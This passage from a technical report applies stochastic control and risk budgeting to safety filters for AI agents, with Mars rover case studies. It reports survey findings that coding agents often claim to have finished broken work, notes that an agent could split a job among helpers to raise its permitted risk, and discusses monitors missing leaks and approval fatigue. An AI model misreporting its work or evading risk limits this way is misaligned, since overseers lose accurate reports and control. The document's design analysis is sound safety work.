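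A controller can also adjust its limits according to past violations rather than the risk it has taken. In *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013) track how much a system has violated a limit so far. Their controller tightens the next limit if the average is too high and loosens it if the average is low. This suits a building that may be a little too warm for a set number of hours a year, but it would be a poor rule for data leaks. With a permitted average of 1 percent, 99 calls without a leak would leave room for a leak that is certain to happen on the hundredth. Under a mission-wide limit, the risk the agent took on earlier calls still counts, even if nothing leaked.

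### A short forecast inside a long mission

Wang and Gros's 2021 scheme always plans to the end of the mission, so the forecast gets shorter as the mission proceeds. They left a receding horizon of fixed length to later work. In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022), they called their earlier solution tentative and wrote that they knew of no stochastic MPC scheme that rigorously guaranteed mission-wide safety. In 2025, Fiacchini and colleagues listed mission-wide constraints as future work for their method.

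Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) provide such a guarantee for linear systems in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*. Their method builds one tube for the entire mission before it starts. In their example, an inverted pendulum must stay within its limits for 100 steps with at least 90 percent probability, while the controller plans only 20 steps ahead. They recorded 750 sequences of disturbances and calculated how far each would push the pendulum from its planned path. They used 250 sequences to set the tube's shape and the other 500 to make it wide enough to contain a new path from start to finish with the required probability.

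Each 20-step forecast then uses the part of the tube that covers its steps. Replanning doesn't add another 10 percent risk each time, because the tube already covers the errors for the whole mission. This works only because the controller starts each forecast from the predicted state, as in Hewing and colleagues' indirect feedback.

In a version with noisy sensors, 99 percent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed within the limits, and the tube contained 92.3 percent of new error paths. A tube based on Boole's inequality and only the mean and variance of the noise would have had to be about 49 standard deviations wide in every direction. With exact measurements, replanning over 20 steps reduced the objective being minimized by 1.9 percent on average, compared with planning all 100 steps once at the start.

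Vogel and colleagues' method requires a known mission length and independent recordings of disturbances, each as long as the mission. An operator could record complete runs of a routine job such as processing invoices, but could hardly do so for a one-off database migration.

Other researchers have looked for the best way to allocate a mission's risk. Wang and Gros (2022) solve the problem exactly, but they add an entire function to the state, which makes the calculation much harder. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) show that it is enough to add one yes-or-no value recording whether the run has been safe so far. For tasks with no final step, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* adds a marker for the first failure and does most of the computing in a training phase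 before the task starts.

These optimal solutions can behave in ways that few operators would want. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give an example with two actions. One costs nothing but always fails, and the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the mission must succeed with a probability of at least 25 percent, the solution with the lowest average cost is to toss a coin between them. The controller then deliberately fails in half of the runs to reduce cost, although always choosing the second action would double the success rate to 50 percent. In a simulation with a delivery robot, the standard method also gave up on some deliveries. Counting only the cost of successful runs removed the incentive to give up and reduced the average cost of those runs from 21.8 to 19.7.

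A filter that stays close to the proposed action has no such reason to favor failure. But a limit on the chance of at least one failure stops restricting the agent once a failure has happened. An agent that has leaked one customer's file could still leak thousands more, so the filter needs a separate limit that still applies after the first failure.

### The underwater vehicle's budget

Han, Jasour and Williams (2023), in *Real-Time Tube-Based Non-Gaussian Risk Bounded Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, accounted for risk in a simple way when planning for a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle chose from five short, precomputed manoeuvres, each with a tube around its path. At every planning cycle it picked a manoeuvre whose tube was acceptably safe, carried out two steps and chose again.

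They allowed a total risk of 0.2 and assumed that the vehicle would need at most 100 cycles. Half of the budget covered the uncertain size of the obstacles. The other half covered the chance of leaving the tube, at 0.001 per cycle:

0.1 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.2

One run reached the goal after 34 cycles, so its risk bound was 0.1 + 34 × 0.001 = 0.134. In a larger test, all 100 vehicles reached the goal, the slowest in 37 cycles. Assuming 100 cycles was therefore safe, but it left most of the tube budget unused.

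The obstacle risk appears only once in the sum, and the paper justifies this only briefly. Counting it once makes sense if a single random draw sets the size of all the obstacles for the whole run, because passing them repeatedly then adds no further collision risk from their size. If each obstacle had its own random size, passing close to three of them could carry a risk of up to 0.3. The tube probability applies to each time step separately, and each cycle contains two steps, so a strict sum would add 0.002 per cycle and reach 0.168 after 34 cycles, which is still within the budget.

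Risk accounting for an agent would need the same division. The agent may have misunderstood the request, and the operator could count that risk once, as long as the filter includes everything that could go wrong because of it. The operator would need to count the risk of new errors separately for each call.

### Tasks with no fixed length

An AI agent rarely knows at the start how many calls a task will take. A failed test may lead to ten more edits, and a search may turn up another folder to check. The same risk per call has very different results depending on the length:

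| Tool calls | Total risk at 0.1% per call | Limit per call for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 0.002% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.0002% |

The simplest solution is to assume a maximum task length, as Han and colleagues did. An agent that reaches the maximum would have to stop safely and ask for more. If the operator sets the maximum at 5,000 calls as a precaution, a job that takes 50 calls will use only a hundredth of its risk budget.

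Alternatively, the allowance could shrink over time. If call k may carry a risk of at most Δ/(k(k + 1)), the total risk never exceeds Δ, however long the task runs. With Δ = 1 percent, the first call would get 0.5 percent and the hundredth about 0.0001 percent. This schedule fits agents badly, because many tasks begin with harmless reading and end with a payment or a release.

It would be better to divide the risk budget according to the consequences of each call than to split it evenly. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls, of which 480 read files or edit a disposable copy, and 20 send messages or change live records. If the first group carries almost no risk, a 1 percent budget leaves 0.05 percent for each of the other 20, which is 25 times as much as an even split over all 500. The filter should count a call's risk against the budget when the agent can no longer prevent the harm, even if the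 harm comes later. For the midnight script, that would be when the agent finishes, at the latest, since nobody would be there to cancel it.

The risk total must also include the filter's own mistakes. *CENTRY* (2026) applies receding-horizon control to risk ratings of AI systems. It proves that if the ratings always stay within their limits, the probability that the real risk exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the missed-danger rates over all steps and three types of rating. To keep that sum to 1 percent over 500 steps, the average missed-danger rate would have to be below about 1 in 150,000 per step for each type of rating. For comparison, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor missed 2 violations in 72 leak-prone runs.

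Some systems renew their budgets during a task. The filter in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) checks that each candidate path stays within a budget, which the robot can renew in certain places. The monitor in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies its budget to a sliding window of recent steps. Renewal suits a resource like battery charge, but risk already taken still counts toward the total probability of failure. A person who approves another 1 percent after the first has run out is accepting a total of up to 2 percent, and the approval request should show that figure. The total must also include the risk from any helper agents. Otherwise, an agent could split one job among ten helpers, each with a new 1 percent budget, and raise the permitted risk to almost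 10 percent.

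## How much useful work does the caution cost?

Conservatism is the gap between the risk an operator allows and the risk the system actually runs. If a filter has a 1 percent limit but holds the actual risk to 0.02 percent, it refuses some actions that the operator would have accepted. Much of this gap comes from approximations that engineers choose for speed or to reduce the data needed. In vehicles, conservatism leads to longer routes and more fuel use. In AI agents, it would mainly lead to blocked actions and interruptions, and the interruptions can make an agent less safe if people start approving requests without reading them.

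### Where the extra caution comes from

Boole's inequality adds almost no unnecessary caution if failures are rare and independent. For ten steps with a 0.1 percent risk each, it gives a bound of 1 percent, and the real chance of at least one failure is 0.996 percent. The bound greatly overstates the risk when failures tend to coincide, as they would for an agent that keeps acting on the same misread instruction.

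An even split of the risk wastes the share it gives to steps and limits that never come close to failing. With a total risk of 1 percent, ten steps and a four-sided obstacle, an even split over all 40 constraints allows 0.025 percent each, which requires a Gaussian margin of 3.48 standard deviations (σ). *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) avoids some of this waste by using the fact that a vehicle only has to be beyond one side of the obstacle at each step, so the other three constraints need no risk. Dividing the 1 percent by ten instead of 40 cuts the margin to 3.09σ without any extra optimisation.

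Planning as if nobody will correct later errors makes the margins grow with the length of the forecast. For the earlier vehicle with a 10 cm disturbance at every step, the 1 percent margin after 100 steps is 2.3 metres without corrections and 27 cm with them.

Bounds that hold for any distribution sacrifice far more useful work. At 1 percent risk, the Cantelli margin is 9.95σ, against 2.33σ for Gaussian noise. If the noise is Gaussian, staying 9.95σ from the limit reduces the risk of crossing it to about 1 in 10²³. The Cantelli margin is so wide because it also has to cover noise that is tiny 99 times in 100 and jumps to 9.95σ the other time. An agent's errors may look more like that than like a bell curve, since most commands do roughly what the model predicted and a few delete thousands of files, so the wide margin might be justified.

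Engineers who assume a bell curve still have to estimate its mean and variance from data. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour show that if a planner treats the estimated mean as exact, there is a 50 percent chance that the real risk exceeds the limit. More samples make the excess smaller but not less likely. To account for the estimation error, the two researchers add a margin. For a single quantity measured 100 times, the margin for the mean is 0.34 standard deviations at 99.9 percent confidence.

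Planning for the worst case reduced performance the most in these examples. In *Safety and Efficiency in Model Predictive Control for Systems with Uncertainty*, Brüdigam (2022) simulated a car on a three-lane motorway with five other vehicles. One version of the controller assumed that any of them might brake or accelerate as hard as possible at any moment. It never changed lanes and stayed behind a slower vehicle for the whole run. A version that accepted some risk and kept a worst-case plan only as a backup overtook smoothly. The cost function totalled 40,300 for the first version and 11.32 for the second. It adds up squared deviations, mainly from the target speed, so the ratio of the two totals is not a ratio of travel times.

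### One hundred obstacle positions

Ono and colleagues measured caution, computing time and real risk on nearly the same obstacle course they used to test penalties. They placed the obstacle at random 100 times, set a 1 percent limit on the chance of failure, and estimated each plan's real risk from a million simulated runs.

| Planner | Average computing time | Average real risk | Average cost |
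|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised risk allocation, with feedback | 54.8 s | 0.96% | 0.666 |
| Optimised risk allocation, without feedback | 25.0 s | 0.95% | 0.672 |
| Even split | 0.42 s | 0.022% | 0.726 |
| Sampling with 100 particles | 41.7 s | 12.4% | 0.635 |

The optimised plans relied on Boole's inequality and still used about 95 percent of the permitted risk, so the inequality can't have wasted much of it. Nearly all of the gap in the third row comes from splitting the risk evenly. The planner that did this ran about one forty-sixth of the permitted risk, yet its plans cost only 9 percent more than the best valid ones. It was also 130 times faster, so this may be a worthwhile trade-off for a filter.

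The sampling method had the lowest cost only because its failure rate was 12 times the limit. It draws 100 possible sequences of disturbances, called particles, and looks for the lowest-cost plan that keeps the share of failures among them within the limit. The optimiser can then fit the path to those 100 sequences and leave it vulnerable to others. More particles would help, but with 300 the method took 4,596 seconds on a single obstacle position, and with 1,000 the computer ran out of memory. All four planners had a correct model of the noise, so the three that stayed within the limit did so under favourable conditions.

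Pilipovsky and Tsiotras made a similar comparison for a docking spacecraft, with a 3 percent risk limit over 15 steps. Splitting the allowed risk evenly across the steps gave an actual risk of 1.23 percent, while optimising the allocation gave 2.998 percent. Two stochastic MPC controllers with even splits had actual risks of 1.13 and 0.105 percent. The more cautious of the two could solve the problem only after the experimenters raised the thrust limit more than fivefold. The even split wasted less of the allowed risk than in the obstacle test, probably because the spacecraft flies close to two of its limits for most of the approach and so needs some of that risk at many steps.

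Using up the remaining risk lowered the spacecraft's cost only slightly, so unused risk is a poor measure of lost performance. Performance depends more on whether the caution rules out a much better option. In another of Ono and colleagues' tests, a vehicle had to cross a room, either through a narrow gap beside an obstacle or by a longer route. With a 10 percent risk limit it took the gap, at a cost of 1.21, but with a 1 percent limit it took the longer route, at a cost of 3.64. Tightening the limit to 0.1 percent raised the cost only to 3.84, because the vehicle was already on the longer route.

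Filtering a tool call is more like choosing a route than setting the width of a margin, because the filter usually either lets an email go out or blocks it. Overestimating the risk doesn't block any useful work if the estimate stays below the limit, but the agent loses the whole action once the estimate exceeds it.

### What less cautious methods give up

Including feedback in the forecast lowered the cost by only about 1 percent in the obstacle test and doubled the computing time. It would matter more over long tasks, where uncorrected errors have time to build up. For a coding agent, including feedback means predicting that the agent will notice a failed test and repair its edit, so that the filter doesn't block every temporary mistake. This works only if the agent does make the repair. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use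 coding agents, and 41 percent said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

Scenario sampling avoids assumptions about the shape of the noise. The planner simulates N random futures and finds the cheapest plan that stays within the limits in all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2019), in *Scenario Optimization for MPC*, give a sufficient number of futures:

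N = (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Here ε is the permitted risk, β is the chance that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails, and d is the number of quantities the planner can choose. For ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁷ and two inputs at each of ten steps, d is 20 and N is about 7,200. With 100 samples, the same formula would guarantee only that the risk is below 72 percent, so the 12.4 percent in the obstacle test is no surprise. (The theorem requires a convex problem, which avoiding an obstacle is not, so even 7,200 samples would not have given Ono and colleagues this guarantee.)

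Other ways of reducing caution require more samples or weaken the guarantee. The planner can also choose how each input should respond to every earlier disturbance. With two disturbances per step, this raises the number of quantities to choose, d, to 200 and the number of samples needed, N, to about 43,000. Alternatively, the planner can discard the samples that restrict it most. With 10,000 samples and 20 quantities to choose, discarding 50 samples allows a plan that better meets the planner's objective but raises the guaranteed risk limit from 0.7 to 2.4 percent.

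A filter that only accepts or rejects one fixed plan needs fewer samples, because no optimiser is fitting the plan to them. About 1,600 simulated futures without a failure would be enough for the same ε and β. At 0.6 seconds per language-model call, running even one-step futures one after another would take 16 minutes.

Engineers can also learn the margin from experience. Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche, in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, let a controller run with one margin for a while, record how often the system breaks the limit, and fit a statistical model of how the violation rate depends on the margin. The controller then tries the smallest margin that the model predicts will be sufficient. On a simulated voltage converter, this method kept the violation rate within one percentage point of the permitted rate and did better on the control objective,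 on average, than three established methods. The difference was largest when the noise was spread evenly over a fixed range. Such noise never exceeds 1.73 standard deviations in a single step, so margins that have to hold for any distribution are far too wide. With Gaussian noise, one of the established methods did about as well.

Learning the margins in that comparison took 825,000 steps (150 rounds of 5,500), and the system may break its limit often while it is learning. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, with a small error. In one run with a 10 percent limit, the violation rate was 10.9 percent. That excess hardly matters, but the same 0.9-point error would nearly double a 1 percent risk. An operator might learn a margin this way for an agent's spending forecasts but would not want to for data leaks, because the controller has to observe violations to learn the margin.

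Brüdigam reduces caution with a method closer to a safety filter. The car follows the risk-limited plan as long as a worst-case backup plan would still exist after the next step, and otherwise switches to the backup. In an emergency test, one vehicle braked to a halt and another swerved in front of the car. The risk-limited planner crashed on its own. With the backup, the car avoided the collision at a cost of 33,400, compared with 42,800 for worst-case planning throughout. The combination also completed 1,000 runs with random traffic without a collision. But it relies on known limits to what the other vehicles can do, such as their maximum braking. For a script that an agent wants to run, the closest thing to such a limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and services the script can reach.

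### False blocks over a long task

If a filter overstated every risk by a factor of 46, it would block any action with a real risk above 0.022 percent, although the operator accepts up to 1 percent. How many harmless actions this affects depends on the agent's work. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of them. Over a task of 300 actions, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

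so about 95 percent of tasks would suffer at least one interruption, and the average task three. If the filter's fallback is to wait for a person, nearly every job that someone leaves running overnight will have stopped by the morning.

The calculation assumes that false blocks are independent. In practice they may cluster, for example when an agent needs the same unusual command 20 times. The average would still be three, but the false blocks would affect fewer tasks, and those tasks would be very annoying to supervise.

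False blocks also make real warnings harder to recognise. The table assumes that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and that the filter blocks all the harmful ones.

| Harmless actions blocked | Tasks with at least one false block | False blocks per task | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 3 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 0.03 | 50% |

If the filter wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless actions, a person would see about 100 false alarms for every real one, and a real one only about once in 33 tasks. For 95 percent of tasks to have no false blocks, the filter could wrongly block no more than about 1 in 5,850 harmless actions.

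### Why too many prompts weaken a filter

People can end the interruptions by approving everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the system had approved actions automatically, for example because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking. According to the paper, users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains. These figures can't measure how often automatic approval ends badly, since few people report sessions where nothing went wrong.

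Many people who keep the approval prompts don't read them closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 36 percent for access to the internet and connected tools, and 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

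Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. Warnings alone therefore seem unlikely to make people review actions more closely.

The survey relies on developers' self-reports and did not test whether more prompts lead to less careful reading. Other evidence makes that explanation plausible. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings they saw repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also notes that Anthropic introduced an automatic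 approval mode for Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue.

People who turn off the prompts may still be paying attention. In usage records cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each request to watching the work as a whole. That can catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes 48,000 files in under two minutes.

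A more cautious filter can therefore be less safe. Suppose a filter refers 99 percent of harmful actions to a person who approves half of all requests without reading them. About half of the harmful actions then go ahead. If the filter instead refers only 90 percent, but asks so rarely that the person reads every request and refuses the harmful ones, 10 percent go ahead.

Designers can reduce the number of approval prompts by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, which would turn 300 requests into 48. This is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found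 that outside the sandbox, users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting an automated review they can't inspect.

The remaining prompts could also be easier to judge. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that most prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. A predictive filter could supply both the expected changes and the means of recovery, because it has to work out both before it can approve an action itself.

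## What have robots in the field shown?

The robots with the longest operational records use worst-case bounds or fixed margins, with simple fallbacks such as stopping. NASA's Perseverance rover has driven a marathon's distance on Mars using this approach, although the conservative approach led to a long detour and contributed to a two-month period when the rover could not drive itself. A planner for underground robots limited conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. Chance constraints have mostly been used in simulations and laboratories.

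| System | Limit on risk | How far ahead | Fallback | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance's AutoNav | Worst-case bounds on clearance, tilt and suspension angles | Paths of about 6 metres | Stop and wait for instructions | Mars, since 2021 |
| STEP | CVaR of a terrain score | A rough route to the goal and a shorter, detailed plan | A stored collision-free path, then braking | Caves, mines and a robotics competition |
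| Auto GCAS | Fixed margin above the terrain | One recovery manoeuvre | Roll level and pull up | US fighter jets, since 2014 |
| Wabersich and colleagues' filter | Chance constraint at each step | 3 seconds | Stored backup plan | Simulated car |

### How Perseverance chooses a path

Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover directly. People mark waypoints along a route, and the rover's self-driving system, AutoNav, finds its own way between them. Its planner, ENav, uses a receding horizon. Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022), in *MLNav*, describe the search, and IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) adds figures from the rover team's paper in IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics. One cycle runs as follows:

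1. Build a height map of the ground from pairs of camera images.
2. Rank about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, by estimated driving time to the goal and the roughness of the ground.
3. Starting at the top of the ranking, run a collision check called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation). Stop after a set number of checks if at least one path has passed.
4. Follow the best path that passed, and plan again, usually without stopping.

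ENav can detect hazards up to 50 feet (15 metres) away, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. This is further than the rover's candidate paths reach.

ENav ranks the paths before checking them for collisions because the check is slow on the rover's processor, which is about as powerful as a home computer from the late 1990s. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports that checking one rover position took 10 to 15 milliseconds on that type of processor. Checking all 1,700 paths every 25 cm would take 7 to 10 minutes if the planner did not reuse results for shared segments. At its top speed of 4.2 cm per second, the rover covers 6 metres in less than two and a half minutes.

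ACE checks that the rover's underside will clear the rocks and that the rover won't tilt too far. Finding exactly how the six wheels and jointed suspension would settle on uneven ground takes a long numerical calculation, so ACE calculates bounds instead. For each wheel, it draws a box on the map around every place the wheel might touch and finds the highest and lowest ground inside. It then works out the most extreme suspension angles, tilt and body height that those wheel heights allow, and rejects the position if any of them breaks a limit.

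If these calculations put the rover's underside between 55 and 65 cm above a reference level, and the highest rock beneath it reaches 40 cm, the clearance is between 15 and 25 cm. ACE uses the lower figure, 15 cm, and needs no probabilities for the values in between.

### Less caution from a better model

Earlier Mars rovers used a planner called GESTALT, which treated the rover as a single point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius. The rover therefore could not straddle a rock, even one low enough to fit safely underneath it. ACE still assumes the worst case, but it uses the wheels' positions, so it can let the rover straddle such rocks.

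Otsu and colleagues compared the methods on 80 simulated terrains, with a goal 20 metres away. They used their own version of the older method because the flight software was difficult to transfer. A third planner used an exact collision check, which would be too slow for a real rover but provides a baseline for measuring how much the approximations reduce performance.

| Ground covered by rocks | Reached the goal, older method | Reached the goal, ACE | Extra distance, ACE | Extra distance, exact check |
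|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | At least 95% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 15% | None | At least 95% | 12% | Almost none |
| 20% | None | Much lower | 33% | 3% |

The planner with the exact check always reached the goal, so most of the older method's failures at 10 percent rock cover came from its crude model of the rover. ACE removed nearly all of those failures without accepting a calculated risk of collision. A safety filter for AI agents might similarly block fewer safe actions if it listed every file a command could delete, including files reached through links, instead of blocking every deletion in a folder containing live files.

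ACE's worst-case bounds depend on the accuracy of its terrain map. In simulations with a perfect map, the rover's true position always stayed within the bounds. Otsu and colleagues then drove a test rover for 130 metres at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), using height maps from its cameras. All the measured quantities stayed within the bounds in 98.74 percent of samples. The violations were small, at most 12 mm of clearance and about 3 degrees of tilt, and came from errors in the camera data. With a 15 mm margin added to the measured heights, all samples were within the bounds. The margin roughly matched the largest height error, so the result doesn't show that 15 mm would be enough on other terrain.

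In 42 days of tests with a larger rover, ACE's bounds were again almost always right. The rover became able to cross about 40 metres of ground with 15 percent rock cover. However, the team describes these results as largely qualitative because the terrain and software kept changing.

### When no path passes

ENav can fail to find a safe path even when one exists. In simulations by Daftry and colleagues, it reached the goal in every run on easy terrain but in 69.9 percent of runs on complex terrain. Sometimes the only safe path is so far down the ranking that the rover runs out of time before checking it.

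Their alternative, MLNav, trains a neural network to predict where ACE will find collisions and uses the predictions to improve the ranking. A path must still pass ACE's check before the rover follows it, so a poor prediction may waste time but can't let an unsafe path through. With the same settings as the original planner, MLNav raised the success rate on complex terrain only slightly, to 72.5 percent, but reduced the average number of collision checks from 377 to 283. A version with a larger set of paths succeeded in 78.8 percent of runs. On terrain data that Perseverance had recorded on Mars, the network cut the number of checks by a factor of ten.

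A filter for agents could benefit from dividing the work in the same way. A language model could suggest which fallback or corrected action to try first, and a slower, more reliable check could make the decision. The filter would then run the slower check far less often, without relying on the language model for safety.

### Driving five kilometres in a month

Perseverance's month-long journey to an ancient river delta in spring 2022 gives good evidence of how often AutoNav stops. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, by Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, reports that the rover covered 5,063 metres in 24 drives, with AutoNav choosing the path for 94.8 percent of the distance. Twenty-two drives continued until the allotted time ran out, one ended when a software bug reset the rover's computer, and one ended because AutoNav found no safe path.

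That last drive had to pass between the rims of two craters. Human planners had marked both as keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter. By then the rover had driven about 470 metres since operators last corrected its position estimate, which had become so uncertain that no path through the gap was guaranteed to avoid both zones. The rover stopped after 14 metres that day, as the operators had expected. They used new images to correct the estimate and confirm where the rims were. On the next drive, the rover covered 245 metres.

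Recursive feasibility is meant to prevent this situation, but here the rover lost less than a day's driving. Almost nothing on Mars moves, so a rover that stops on stable ground can usually wait safely for help. If the half-moved online shop in the earlier example stopped in the same way, customers would stay locked out.

AutoNav's conservative checks also affected the choice of route. The straight line to the delta was only 2.4 km long, but it crossed dense rocks and sand where the checks would often have stopped the rover. The team chose a 4.8 km route around the area instead. They expected to cover 200 to 250 metres a day on the long route, and less than 50 metres on many days on the short one. They forecast 22 drives for the long route, and it took 24. The team could plan around the filter because they knew where it would be too cautious. An operator could likewise give an agent tasks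 that its filter handles well.

For the last three days of the campaign, the operators extended each day's route before they knew where the previous drive had ended. They could do this because AutoNav checked every path on the spot. The rover covered 700 metres this way.

### The rest of the record

By June 2026, Perseverance had driven 42.195 km, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). AutoNav steered for only part of that distance. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of driving has been autonomous. According to its breakdown up to December 2025, the rover detected hazards and steered around them in a full hazard-avoidance mode that covered 31.9 km, or about 75 percent of the commanded distance. For another 23 percent, it followed a path from Earth without acting on its own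 hazard checks. The 90 percent figure presumably uses a broader definition of autonomy.

The rover's longest single-day drive, in June 2025, covered 411.7 metres, 403 of them with full hazard avoidance. Opportunity, the previous rover to hold the record, drove 219 metres in 2005.

For two months in spring 2024, however, AutoNav could not drive because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both. The software allowed a maximum tilt of 16 degrees, based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. That limit had allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor during the first three years, but it was too strict for the firmer slopes ahead. The team later changed this and other limits after running many randomised simulations, and began using the updated software in August 2025. Engineers on Earth thus used probabilities to help choose the limits, but the rover does not calculate a probability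 of failure before each movement.

The worst trouble came from ground properties that AutoNav does not assess. It checks only the shape of the terrain, so people have to mark possible sand traps. In autumn 2024, the team chose a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked easy because it resembled ground the rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than expected, and the rover slipped so much that several drives ended early. The operators got it up the hill by moving to a rockier side and sometimes driving backwards or across the slope. On another hill, the rover moved forward less than 6 percent of the distance its wheels turned (a slip of more than 94 percent), and the team gave up on reaching the rock they wanted to study.

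Operators have also relaxed a safety check by hand. The rover measures its movement by comparing successive images, but one 75-metre stretch was so featureless that this failed 34 times, 42 percent of all such failures in the mission. After the failures stopped two drives, the operators switched off the usual protection for the next drive and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose this distance because, according to its mechanical specifications, the rover can free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The firm ground also made them more confident. An operator who loosens an agent's filter could use similar evidence of how far things can go wrong before the fallback stops working.

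In February 2026, the rover also became able to correct its position estimate on its own, by comparing its images with a map made from orbit. The processor it uses for this has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts the result only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 cm. The first successful use took three attempts. These corrections should reduce the kind of uncertainty that stopped the rover between the craters.

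No accident has ended Perseverance's mission, but 31.9 km of driving is too short a distance to confirm that the risk is very low. If the chance of a mission-ending accident were the same for every kilometre, this record would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as about one per 11 km. The real rate is probably much lower, but the evidence for that comes mainly from knowledge of the rover and its terrain.

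### A route planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by generative AI. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Anthropic's Claude models used orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples and to produce a path with waypoints.

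Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. These commands were what the AI-agent literature calls a proposed action, and they went through three further checks.

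The first was a simulation in which JPL ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. NASA JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Neither account gives a probability of failure.

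Human drivers then reviewed the route. JPL announced that the AI planned it "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic reports that the engineers made minor changes. In one place, the route led through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The drivers used ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen to divide the route there more precisely.

On Mars, the rover still chose its own path between waypoints. The animation in NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options the rover evaluated from moment to moment on the second drive. If a waypoint had led toward a boulder, the rover's own path planning would therefore have been another check before it moved.

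The onboard check examines only the shape of the ground, so it would have helped less with loose sand. Human review was valuable here because the drivers had information the planner lacked and looked for a hazard the rover assesses poorly. Likewise, in an agent's workflow, a second language model that reads the same text as the first would add less protection than a check that looks up the actual files or recipients.

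Both drives succeeded, but with only two trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent at 95 percent confidence. The drives also don't show how well the checks catch serious mistakes, since the plans needed only minor changes. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed for route planning. That saving would last only if people can keep reviewing routes faster than they could draw them.

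### Tail risk underground

STEP, a planner for robots in caves and mines, uses probabilities on board. Researchers at JPL and Caltech developed it for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's competition for robots that explore tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves. In *STEP* (2021), Fan, Otsu and colleagues tested the first version on wheeled and legged robots in an abandoned subway and a lava tube. In *STEP* (2023), Dixit, Fan and colleagues described an extended version and tested it in a cave, a mine and the Kentucky cavern that hosted the competition's final.

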